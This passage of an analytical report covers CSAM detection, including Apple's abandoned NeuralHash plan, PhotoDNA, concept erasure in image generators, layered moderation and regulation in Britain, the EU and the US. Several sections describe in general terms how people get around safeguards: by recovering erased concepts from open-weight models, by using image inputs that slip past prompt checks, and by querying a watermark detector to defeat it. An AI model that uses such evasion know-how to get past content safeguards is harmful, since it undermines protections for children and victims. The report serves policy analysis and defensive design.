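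3. The phone packs the hidden result, the hash and a small copy of the photo into an encrypted "safety voucher", which it uploads with the photo.
4. Once an account has enough matches, initially 30, Apple's servers can open the vouchers of the matching photos but no others.
5. A second, secret hash and then a human reviewer check those matches before Apple disables the account and reports it to NCMEC. The owner can appeal.

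Step 4 relies on threshold secret sharing, which splits a key into shares so that a set number of them can rebuild it and any smaller number reveals nothing. With a threshold of two, the key can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share can be a point on that line. If the line is $y = 7 + 3x$, the key is 7. The point (1, 10) alone doesn't reveal the key, because lines through it cross the axis at every possible height. Adding the point (2, 13) determines the line and gives the key. A threshold of 30 works the same way, using a curve that takes 30 points to determine. Phones would also upload some dummy vouchers so that Apple could not count an account's matches below the threshold.

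Apple wanted outsiders to be able to verify the system. The list and the matching code would ship inside the operating system and be identical for every user. Apple would publish a fingerprint of the encrypted list, which users could compare with the fingerprint of the list on their phones. An auditor could confirm that every entry came from child safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions. In its security review, Apple assumed that one of these organisations might submit pictures other than child abuse images, by mistake or under coercion.

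These protections limited what the system could find. Apple could learn nothing about an account with only a few listed images, and anyone who turned off iCloud Photos avoided the check.

### From announcement to withdrawal

Within two weeks, a developer had extracted NeuralHash, the phone's half of the system, from an iPhone operating system already in use, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (18 August 2021). The article reported that someone else had then produced a collision. Apple replied that this was not the version it would use to detect CSAM.

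Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* concluded that the news changed little. Apple already had some protection against forged matches, and people who wanted to evade the check could turn off iCloud Photos. But the extraction drew attention to a practical problem with running a neural hash on many kinds of phone. Rounding differences can change a few digits of the hash from one device to another, and Apple's system needed exact matches.

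Apple paused the plan in early September 2021, according to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning*, and abandoned it in December 2022. Gizmodo quoted the company's statement that "Children can be protected without companies combing through personal data".

Apple gave fuller reasons only after Gardner (2023), head of the Heat Initiative, a child safety group, wrote to its chief executive. She argued that the 2021 design had shown privacy and child safety could coexist, and asked Apple to return to it. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, replied on 31 August 2023 that Apple could not build the system without endangering its users' security and privacy. He wrote that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit, and that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance for other kinds.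 He added that on other platforms, innocent people had come under suspicion for sharing ordinary pictures of their babies.

The reply does not explain which part of the 2021 design had failed. Neuenschwander asked how users could be sure that nobody had retargeted such a tool, but he did not say why the safeguards Apple offered in 2021, published fingerprints and outside audits, would not work. The baby pictures are also a poor example, because a list of known images has no entry for a parent's new photograph. Apple's system would have flagged one only through a false match. The danger of flagging such a photograph is greater with classifiers, which also assess new images.

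Apple kept another check that runs on the phone, Communication Safety, which it had announced alongside the CSAM plan. It warns children when they receive or try to send nude pictures. By 2023 Apple had turned it on by default for all child accounts and extended it to video. This check also examines private pictures, but it raises far fewer concerns about surveillance by Apple because the company learns nothing from it.

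### Security and surveillance

Critics of client-side scanning raise security and surveillance objections. The security objections are that the system could fail at its stated purpose or endanger its users, while the surveillance objections concern what a government or company could do with it even if it worked perfectly.

In *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson and twelve other security researchers make both cases. On security, they argue that people can study software on their own phones and experiment until they find a way to evade it or forge a match. Scanning software also gives hackers another component to attack on every phone. And a phone has less computing power than a data centre and cannot compare activity across many accounts the way spam filters on servers do. Deryck and colleagues add that client-side scanning with PhotoDNA would put a large database of hashes on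 every device, and that those hashes reveal rough shapes from the original pictures.

Better engineering could reduce these risks but would not answer the surveillance objection, because a more accurate hash would also be better at finding photographs of a protest. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel consider client-side scanning "highly problematic" even with an accurate and reliable hash, because governments could extend it to other content.

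Apple promised to refuse any such demand. Abelson and colleagues doubt that it always could, because it had already given way to governments elsewhere, moving Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company and removing an opposition voting app from its Russian app store. Requiring each hash to come from two jurisdictions would not help if allied governments, such as those of Russia and Belarus, submitted the same hashes. Apple answered that its reviewers would notice pictures that were not CSAM, so a government would have to coerce them too. These safeguards would make it hard to change the list's purpose secretly, but offer little protection against a law that openly orders Apple to change it.

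Scanning on servers carries some of the same danger, and Apple's plan was better in one respect. A platform can add entries to the list on its own servers without outsiders knowing, whereas Apple would have published a fingerprint of each new list. But a server can scan only what users upload. Software on a phone could also scan files that never leave the phone, and in Apple's plan only the company's own policy and code prevented that.

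Both objections applied to Green Dam, software that the Chinese government required on all new PCs in 2009, supposedly to block pornography. According to Abelson and colleagues, it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. It was so badly written that any website a user visited could take control of the computer.

The European Union has been debating a law on detecting CSAM since 2022. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed in November 2025 on a position that includes voluntary detection, but its presidency has since revived plans to scan private communications. By 1 December 2026, 594 scientists and other experts from 34 countries had signed *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), which calls on lawmakers to allow detection only for suspects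 whom a judicial authority has identified. By contrast, IWF's *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse Imagery in E2EE Environments* presents checks before upload as the key to stopping the spread of abuse images on encrypted services while protecting privacy.

### PhotoDNA and the value of secrecy

PhotoDNA stayed out of public view for much longer. Companies ran it on their servers under licences and non-disclosure agreements, and NCMEC shared its hash list in confidence, as Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple’s Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* (2021) explains. A working copy leaked in 2021, around the time of the first NeuralHash collisions. Outsiders could then compute PhotoDNA hashes but still did not know how the function worked. Deryck and colleagues published the first mathematical description of it in March 2026.

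A company that installs a function on its customers' devices cannot expect it to stay secret. PhotoDNA's design remained largely secret for about twelve years before the first partial leak and nearly seventeen before a full description, while NeuralHash's stayed secret for 13 days after Apple's announcement. Running on servers only partly explains PhotoDNA's longer secrecy, since Apple's plan also attracted enormous attention and PhotoDNA never had to run on a billion phones.

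Secrecy makes attacks harder. In the DualShield tests, unprotected neural hashes held up much better against black-box attacks than against white-box ones. Madden and colleagues found PDQ and NeuralHash fairly robust in tests that allowed only black-box access. Deryck and colleagues report that attacks based on their description of PhotoDNA took seconds or minutes on a laptop, compared with hours on many machines in earlier work.

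The same secrecy kept outsiders from testing PhotoDNA. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel could check its claimed error rate only with leaked code. They want companies to publish the designs of perceptual hash functions and the procedures used to test them.

Abelson and colleagues appeal to the old cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Cryptographic systems can achieve this because their security depends on a secret key, which the owner can change after a leak. A standard perceptual hash has no key, so publishing its design gives an evader everything needed to test altered copies in private. The principle is therefore a good reason not to rely on secrecy, but it does not show that publication is harmless.

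Platforms can keep some parts of a matching system secret and open others to testing. Apple's plan kept the list and the second hash secret but let outsiders inspect the hash function on the phone. Hiding that function better might have hindered evasion but would have undermined Apple's claim that outsiders could verify the system. Educated Guesswork suggested that Apple publish statistics on how often both hashes falsely matched the same picture, without revealing the second hash. Abelson and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors, who would otherwise commit a crime by possessing the images they need to check.

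### Hosted and downloaded generators

A company that runs an image generator on its own servers has much the same control as a platform that runs PhotoDNA. It can limit how many pictures each user requests, keep records, and check each picture before delivering it. If testers find a prompt that brings back an erased car, the company can block that prompt immediately and replace the model later.

These controls matter because repeated queries reveal how a system works. Abelson and colleagues describe query control as the only real defence known in 2021 against people who try to copy a machine-learning model by querying it. The company watches the queries and cuts off anyone who appears to be extracting the model. Young and colleagues similarly warn that attackers who can freely query a watermark detector, which looks for hidden marks in AI-made pictures, can use its answers to learn how to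 defeat it.

A simple calculation shows how monitoring and erasure can support each other. Suppose each attempt produces the erased concept with probability $r$, and the company notices each attempt with probability $m$ and closes the account at once. If attempts are independent, the chance that the user gets the concept by the time the company closes the account is

$$P = \frac{r}{r + m - rm}$$

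The table assumes that the company notices 2% of attempts. The company can't see attempts on a downloaded copy, so $m$ is zero and $P$ is 1.

| Success rate per attempt | Downloaded model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | Certain in the end | 94% |
| 1 in 100 | Certain in the end | 34% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Certain in the end | 5% |

Monitoring matters a great deal when erasure is strong but hardly at all when it is weak, because the user then succeeds before anyone notices. But someone who can open 20 new accounts raises the 5% to 62%, so the company also has to recognise people who come back under another name.

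The developer of an open-weight model has none of these controls. Users can test their copies without limit, retrain them, and keep the old version after the developer releases a better one. Phones can receive corrections, but Abelson and colleagues noted in 2021 that most Android phones in use were insecure because their makers had stopped updating them. A downloaded model likewise stays uncorrected unless its user chooses to replace it.

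An iPhone owner could avoid the check by turning off iCloud Photos. Similarly, someone who wants an erased concept may not need to attack the erased model, because they can use an older one that still has the concept. Erasing Van Gogh's style from a new release of Stable Diffusion does not change the copies of version 1.4 that people already have.

One advantage of open-weight models is that outsiders can test them. Most of what researchers know about the weaknesses of erasure comes from white-box tests on models such as Stable Diffusion. If a company erases a concept from a model that only it can inspect, outsiders can judge the result only from the images they receive, and they can't tell whether the erasure or a separate filter stopped a request. Keeping the model secret, as with PhotoDNA, makes work harder for both attackers and independent testers.

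The surveillance objection also applies to hosted models, because monitoring means keeping records of what people ask for. It does not apply in that form to erasure, since a model with a concept erased sends no records to anyone when it runs on someone's own computer. A developer could still misuse erasure to remove a political subject, and users might mistake the gap for an ordinary limitation of the model.

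### Testing the analogy

The argument from hash matching to concept erasure has four premises:

1. Both defences replace a human judgement with something a computer can calculate.
2. The calculation and the judgement disagree in some cases.
3. People with enough access can find those cases.
4. Attempts to remove the disagreement harm innocent content.

If all four hold, erasure should fail against determined people with white-box access, as hash matching has.

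Both defences meet the first premise, but in different ways. A platform calculates the distance between hashes instead of asking a person whether two pictures look the same. A developer trains a model to respond differently to certain prompts instead of asking a person whether each picture shows a car. After training, the model does not test whether a picture shows a car, and nothing else examines the finished picture unless the developer adds a separate check.

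The second premise is better supported for hash matching than for concept erasure. Any usable hash must have a boundary where matches stop, and measurements on several hashes have found that boundary close to the listed images. No similar argument shows that every erased model must still be able to produce the concept. There is strong evidence that models keep this ability when a method only steers them away from the concept, but a method that destroyed the ability might leave nothing to find. *VisualErase*'s result for Van Gogh's style leaves this possibility open.

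On the third premise, the person attacking erasure has the easier task. Someone evading a hash match has to keep the picture recognisable as the one on the list, while someone trying to recover the erased concept "car" will accept a picture of any car, from any angle and in any colour. A generator also gives more feedback, because each attempt returns a whole picture, whereas a platform may show only whether an upload stayed up.

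Someone evading server-side matching can alter the picture but not the platform's hash function, while someone who downloads an open-weight model can alter the model itself. Further training can even add a concept that the model had never learned, as the experiment with the cartoon cat Sprigatito showed. The conclusion therefore holds for open-weight models even if the second premise is false, because someone could train a concept back into a model after an erasure had removed every trace of it.

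The fourth premise holds for both defences as a tendency, though better methods have reduced both kinds of error at once.

The most important difference, which the four premises don't cover, is that hash matching compares one existing picture at a time with a list that can grow, while erasure is a single change made in advance that has to cover every picture anyone will ever request. If an altered copy gets past hash matching, moderators can add its hash to the list and stop that copy from then on, even if the new entry catches few other variants. A developer who finds a gap in an erasure has to edit the model again, which may disturb earlier erasures, and then persuade everyone with a downloaded copy to replace it.

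Partial success is therefore more useful in hash matching than in concept erasure. A system that blocks 80% of uploaded copies of a video greatly reduces how many people see it, even if a few skilled evaders get through. If an erased model fails to produce the concept 80% of the time, a persistent user will still get it after a handful of attempts and can then make as many new pictures as they like. Even weak erasure helps with people who would see the concept only by accident or would give up after one try.

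A company that hosts a generator can narrow this gap by checking each picture before delivering it. The check works on one finished picture at a time, as hash matching does, and the company can update it without changing the model. A separate check packaged with a downloaded model gives much less protection, because the user can turn it off.

Some lessons from matching therefore apply to hosted models but not to open-weight ones. Limiting queries, keeping one check secret and correcting mistakes as they appear all require the developer to control the machine. The lesson about access applies to both. A test in which people could only submit prompts gives little evidence about a model that anyone can download. The failure rates from matching do not carry over to concept erasure. Neither do the guarantees of certified robustness, because they cover small changes to a particular picture, and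 someone looking for an erased concept need not start from a particular picture or prompt.

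## The layers that platforms and regulators settled on

No single check is reliable enough for a large platform to use alone, so platforms combine several. A typical platform compares uploads with lists of known hashes, runs classifiers on pictures that aren't on the lists, has people review some of what the software flags, reports confirmed CSAM to a body such as NCMEC, and bans the account. Users can appeal. British regulation now covers much of this process, and companies that run image generators have built a similar process around their models.

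### What each layer adds

A classifier is a neural network trained on labelled pictures to score how likely a new picture is to belong to a category. The platform flags everything above a chosen score. Because a classifier responds to what a picture shows, it can find images that nobody has listed, and it may catch a rotated copy that no longer matches the original's hash. But a high score is an estimate, while a match with a verified list means an expert has probably already seen the picture and judged it illegal.

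| Layer | What it adds | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Hash matching | Finds copies of confirmed images | New images and successful evasion |
| Classifier | Finds new images and some altered copies | Images unlike its training examples, and more false alarms |
| Human review | Rejects false matches and bad classifier scores | Anything the software never flagged |
| Report to NCMEC | Lets police look for offenders and victims | Reports with too little detail to act on |
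| Account ban | Stops further uploads from that account | People who return under another name |
| Appeal | Corrects mistakes that survived review | Mistakes that nobody appeals |

Platforms don't always review a match before acting on it. The British government's press release *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (DCMS, 2026) presents it as an advantage that a platform can remove a matching picture before anyone has to see it. This is fast and spares reviewers, but someone whose picture of a teapot falsely matches a listed image can then only appeal.

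In the United States, human review also affects whether police need a warrant. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that investigators needed one to open files that Google had reported after a hash match, because nobody at Google had looked at them. Two other appeals courts had allowed similar searches.

Even a correct match can lead to the wrong person. Wilde (2026), in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, reports that specialist prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations in 2024 because hijackers had posted abuse material from innocent people's social media accounts. The software had identified the pictures correctly, so a better hash or classifier would not have helped, and a reviewer looking only at the pictures would have confirmed the flags. A prosecutor had to read each referral before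 dropping it.

Thirteen of those prosecutors completed about 14,800 investigations in 2025, or more than 1,100 each, so they have little time to spare. If a platform sends more reports than the police can read, better detection may not lead to more rescued children or convicted offenders.

### The arithmetic of several layers

Suppose a platform has three detectors, and each misses 20% of illegal pictures. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

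$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.008$$

or 0.8%. If the same pictures defeat all three, the share is 20%, and the second and third detectors add nothing. Detectors that cover one another's weaknesses could even do better than 0.8%.

A simple model shows what happens in between. Let a share $q$ of illegal pictures defeat every detector, and let the detectors fail independently on the rest. Each still misses 20% overall, so on the rest it must miss a share $m = (0.2-q)/(1-q)$. The share that gets past all three is then

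$$q + (1-q)\,m^3$$

| Pictures that defeat every detector | Pictures that get past all three |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| 1% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 10.1% |
| 20% | 20% |

As a platform adds similar detectors, a few hard cases soon account for nearly all the misses. If the detectors all miss the same 5% of pictures, adding a fourth of the same quality lowers the overall miss rate only from 5.4% to 5.1%. The platform would gain more from a weaker detector that works on a different principle.

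Two perceptual hashes make a poor pair because the same edit can defeat both. Madden and colleagues found that rotation usually defeats PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash. A hash and a classifier should share fewer failures, because a rotated picture of a bicycle still shows a bicycle. But independent failures are most plausible for pictures that nobody chose with the checks in mind, since an adversary looks for pictures that defeat every layer at once.

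Multiplying separate test results is therefore risky. A platform can instead run the same pictures through all its detectors and count how many get past every one. If the first detector misses 20% of the pictures, the second misses half of those, and the third misses 80% of the rest, then 8% get past all three, ten times the figure for independent failures.

More detectors also produce more false alarms. If each of three detectors wrongly flags 1% of innocent pictures, and the platform acts on any flag, it could wrongly act on up to 3% of them. Human review reduces false alarms, but reviewers also miss some illegal pictures. If the detectors find 99.2% of illegal pictures and reviewers mistakenly dismiss 5% of those, the platform acts on 94.2% of all illegal pictures.

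### Classifiers for images nobody has listed

How far a platform can trust a classifier's flag depends on how common illegal pictures are among those it scans. Let $\pi$ be that share, $s$ the share of illegal pictures the classifier catches, and $f$ the share of innocent ones it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged picture is illegal is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

Wilde cites internal research by the prosecutors' office in North Rhine-Westphalia, in which classifiers wrongly flagged 5% to 7% of pictures in material that police had already seized. Such classifiers flag pictures of flowers as well as babies in nappies. The researchers had tuned theirs to miss as little as possible, which makes sense when examining a suspect's hard drive.

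Suppose a classifier catches 95% of illegal pictures and wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones. If one picture in ten on a seized drive is illegal, 68% of the classifier's flags are correct. If one upload in a million to a platform is illegal, only about one flag in 53,000 is correct. The platform would set a much stricter cut-off and accept more misses. But even if the classifier wrongly flagged only one innocent picture in 1,000 and missed no more illegal ones than before, only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

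Wilde accepts that better models, stricter cut-offs and more reviewers can reduce this problem. Her main objection is that nobody can establish beforehand how accurate a search for unseen material will be. She argues that such a search, unlike matching against a list, has no "answer sheet", because by definition nobody has identified the images yet.

A developer can only partly measure how well a classifier detects new images. The developer can keep some confirmed images out of training and test the classifier on them, or wait for newly confirmed images and see how many the classifier would have caught. Reviewers can also count how many of the classifier's flags are wrong. But none of these tests include images that nobody ever finds, and new images may differ from those in last year's test.

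Hash matching has a similar gap, because nobody can count the altered copies that evaded it. The difference between detecting known and unseen material is large, but it is too strong to say that error rates can be measured only for known material. Wilde's practical proposal doesn't depend on that claim. Lawmakers would treat the two kinds of detection separately and require a credible plan for testing the detection of unseen material before anyone deploys it.

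Child protection groups reply that detecting known images is not enough. ECPAT (2026), an international network against the sexual exploitation of children, argues that detecting unknown material is how new victims are found. A hash match can reveal someone who possesses or shares abuse images and who may also be abusing a child, but the matched image shows a victim whose abuse has already been documented. A classifier can find the first image of a child nobody yet knows is in danger.

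### Britain's rules

Ofcom enforces Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 partly through codes of practice that recommend particular measures, though platforms can sometimes meet their duties in other ways. Ofcom (2026) explains that a platform that doesn't use hash matching for intimate images must prove that its own methods are equally effective. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

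The table shows the position in early December 2026. Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026), a statement dated 16 November, added most of the measures that are still pending, and ministers put them before Parliament the same day.

| Measure | Position |
|---|---|
| Hash matching for CSAM on the services first covered | Already in the codes |
| Hash matching for intimate images shared without consent | Expected in place since 30 September 2026 |
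| Hash matching for CSAM on more services, including pornography sites that host users' uploads | Awaits Parliament |
| Hash matching for terrorist content | Awaits Parliament |
| Detection of previously unseen CSAM | Awaits Parliament |
| Bans for users who generate, share or upload child sexual abuse content | Awaits Parliament |
| Code changes for removing reported intimate images within 48 hours | Consultation due by the end of 2026 |
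| Automatic detection of a wider range of harms | Consultation due in spring 2027 |

According to *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026), the pending measures would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

The rules for intimate images also cover explicit deepfakes. Hash matching works the same way whether a camera or a generator made the picture, so once a victim has submitted the hash of a fake, platforms can use it to look for copies, but not to find new fakes. Ofcom notes that Parliament has also decided to criminalize making or supplying AI tools that can be used to create intimate images.

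The proposed search for unseen CSAM covers only content that users share publicly on large platforms, as Martin reports. That limit protects private messages but leaves unseen images in them to other measures. Ofcom dropped a plan for automatic fraud detection because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for detecting CSAM images. Wilde would dispute that confidence for unseen images. But a mistake on a public post exposes less than one on a private message, because other people can already see the post.

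Under the new rules, platforms would have to permanently ban adults they find sharing CSAM or grooming children. Victims would be exempt, and people who promptly report unwanted images might be too, since a harasser could otherwise send someone CSAM to get them banned. The German cases show that an innocent person could also be banned after someone hijacks their account, even though they are a victim of the crime too.

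Encrypted chats are harder to moderate because the platform can't read them. Ofcom's revised guidance would let platforms judge a whole group by its profile picture, description, or coded terms that a British police report supports. Ofcom admits that such enforcement "may interfere significantly with users' privacy". A group's description is also weaker evidence about any one member than a match on a file that member uploaded.

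Ofcom says it has no power under the Act to regulate devices, so these codes do not require client-side scanning. It may be able to reach private messages through a technology notice, which orders a company to use accredited software. According to Ofcom's *Annual Report on Notices to deal with terrorism content and/or CSEA content* (2026), the regulator can issue a notice only when it considers doing so necessary and proportionate. The government's accuracy standards for such software took effect in September 2026, and by mid-November Ofcom had not announced that any tool had met them. The accreditation rule applies only to notices, so platforms can use unaccredited tools to follow the codes.

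### The European Union and the United States

In the European Union, messaging companies may scan for CSAM but don't have to. The ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of messages, and a temporary exemption from 2021 allowed voluntary scanning. According to CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026), that exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026. The member states restored it on 23 July, and it now runs until 3 April 2028. The new version excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

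The lapsed exemption applied only to interpersonal communications services, such as messaging and email, according to the official title in the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), so the gap did not cover everything a platform hosts. ECLAG's *Joint Statement on the End of EU Legal Basis to Detect CSA* (2026), from a coalition of children's rights groups, overstated the gap when it declared that companies could no longer detect CSAM "on their platforms".

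The EU is still negotiating a permanent law. The anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) describes the positions recorded in a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November:

- At least nine governments want companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming.
- Several others support known and new images, and some want known images only.
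- The European Parliament wants searches only for known images, only among specific users, and only with prior approval.

Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, on the German news site netzpolitik.org, that a judge would give the approval, and that the Commission and the Council disagree with the Parliament on this. The negotiators have provisionally left encrypted content out, and their next meeting is on 8 December. Digital Watch's *EU moves forward on new online child protection rules* adds that the Council's version would set up an EU Centre with its own database of indicators for detecting abuse material.

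Section 2258A of the US federal criminal code, as amended in 2024, requires companies to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC once they know of it but doesn't require them to search for it, so a company that never looks may have little to report. The Take It Down Act of 2025, which shares its name with NCMEC's hashing service, gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for removing intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

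### Objections and replies

The researchers' open letter against the EU proposals calls perceptual hashes "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed", according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026). It warns that an error rate of a few per cent would expose the private information of millions of people. Companies could pass wrongly flagged pictures to organisations such as NCMEC, and the pictures might be stored for years.

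In 2023, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection published its *EU academic letter response*, answering an earlier letter containing similar arguments. The Centre said critics had made the same prediction about PhotoDNA, and "the false positive apocalypse has never materialized". It also asked how the critics could predict millions of daily errors if, as they said, nobody had openly evaluated the technology.

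The available figures on hash matching mostly support the Canadian centre. In 2024, Google's reviewers rejected very few matches, and Meta restored very few of the items it had removed. An error rate of a few per cent is closer to that of the German research classifiers, which nobody had tuned for scanning a platform. But PhotoDNA's record is little guide to the accuracy of classifiers for unseen images, and the lack of a visible disaster is weak evidence when companies don't publish error rates per upload. The letter is also right about security, as the white-box tests of PhotoDNA showed.

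The privacy objection would remain even if detection were perfect. The letter compares scanning messages to putting a camera in every living room to detect domestic disputes. Its signatories want searches limited to suspects. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Joint statement calling for a durable legal framework to protect children* (2026) replies that effective protection is impossible without voluntary detection.

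The dispute over scanning everyone's messages is largely about people whom nobody suspects. Scanning can reveal an offender with no police record, while a search that needs a judge's approval starts with someone already under suspicion. Requiring suspicion first protects innocent users, but also some offenders. With a more accurate hash, strangers see fewer innocent people's pictures, but that doesn't settle whether a company should search those people's messages.

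Encryption divides governments as well as campaigners. France voted for the EU's interim rules but objected that the exclusion of encrypted messages was worded too broadly (Council of the EU, 2026). It also wanted to wait for an expert group's technical proposals. Child safety groups are pressing for a permanent law before Ireland's presidency of the Council ends, and the Internet Watch Foundation warns that delay puts children at risk (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). But even a quick deal on the provisionally agreed terms would leave encrypted messages unscanned.

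### The layers around an image generator

A company that hosts an image generator can intervene at seven points:

1. Before training, it removes known illegal images and filters out unwanted concepts.
2. After training, it can erase a concept or train the model to refuse certain requests.
3. When a user uploads a picture for editing, it compares the picture with hash lists.
4. A classifier checks the prompt.
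5. Another classifier checks the finished picture before delivery.
6. The company attaches a mark showing that its generator made the picture.
7. It keeps records of blocked requests, closes accounts and reports CSAM.

OpenAI described several of these layers in March 2025, when it added image generation to GPT-4o. The chat model could refuse a request, classifiers could block the prompt or any accompanying image, and further checks could block the generated image. The system also refused to imitate the style of a living artist. These refusals leave the style in the model's weights, which matters less for a hosted model than for a downloadable one.

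Some of these layers are likely to fail together. Erasure methods such as ESD and UCE mainly change how the model responds to words, and a prompt check examines the same words. It would have missed the picture-based inputs that Weng and colleagues used to bring back erased objects, because those inputs contained no text. A check on the finished picture covers this gap because it doesn't depend on how the user asked.

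A company can also accidentally create an overlap in what two layers miss. If it uses the same classifier to remove cars from the training data and to check finished pictures, any kind of car the classifier misses, such as one in a watercolour, will stay in the training data and pass the final check.

Overlap matters even more when a user can keep trying. Suppose again that the company notices 2% of attempts and closes the account at once. If three layers each miss 20% of requests independently, 0.8% of attempts succeed, and the user has a 29% chance of getting the picture by the time the account closes. If all three layers miss the same 20%, then 20% of attempts succeed and the chance rises to 93%.

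Once a model has been downloaded, the only protections left are the filtered training data and any changes to the weights, and further training can undo both. This shared weakness makes them a poor example of independent layers, however well each works on ordinary prompts.

### Marks of origin

The mark in step 6 records where a picture came from, so that a platform, a newspaper or an investigator can check later. It does not stop anyone from making the picture. Young and colleagues describe two ways to add the mark. Signed metadata, under the C2PA standard, is a record of the picture's origin and edits that is attached to the file, with a digital signature that becomes invalid if someone changes the record. An invisible watermark slightly changes the picture itself in a way that a decoder can read even after some editing.

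Young and colleagues recommend combining signed metadata with a watermark. The watermark can carry an identifier that leads back to the signed record, so a platform can recover the record when the metadata is missing. They think this combination can provide what they call high-confidence validation, but they don't think fingerprinting, which compares a picture with stored perceptual hashes, can do so. They consider it costly at scale and useful mainly to investigators who examine a doubtful picture by hand.

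This differs from the role of hashes in moderation, where a platform searching for a listed image can tolerate a few false matches if people review them. But a public label that wrongly marks a photograph as fake can do damage before anyone reviews it. Young and colleagues warn of "reversal" attacks, which make a real photograph look synthetic or a synthetic one look real. They therefore suggest that public tools show only high-confidence results.

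A valid mark does not show that a picture is truthful or legal. Older generators and ordinary cameras don't add marks, and someone who runs a model at home can skip the step that adds one, so a picture without a mark did not necessarily come from a camera.

### The developers' commitments

In April 2024, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI and several other companies adopted child safety principles from two American non-profits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human. The companies agreed to look for CSAM in their training data and remove it, to keep pictures of children separate from adult sexual content in that data, to test their models for misuse, and to develop ways of marking generated pictures.

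Amazon's reports to NCMEC are public evidence that at least one of these companies searches its training data, but they don't show how well it searches. A large number of matches can come from a thorough search, a badly contaminated dataset or, as Amazon said of its own scanning, a deliberately loose threshold.

Outsiders have a harder time checking whether companies keep pictures of children apart from adult content, because few outsiders can inspect a private dataset. A company could publish the size of its dataset and how often its detector misses pictures of children in a labelled sample. Both figures are needed because even a detector that finds most such pictures can miss millions in a very large dataset.
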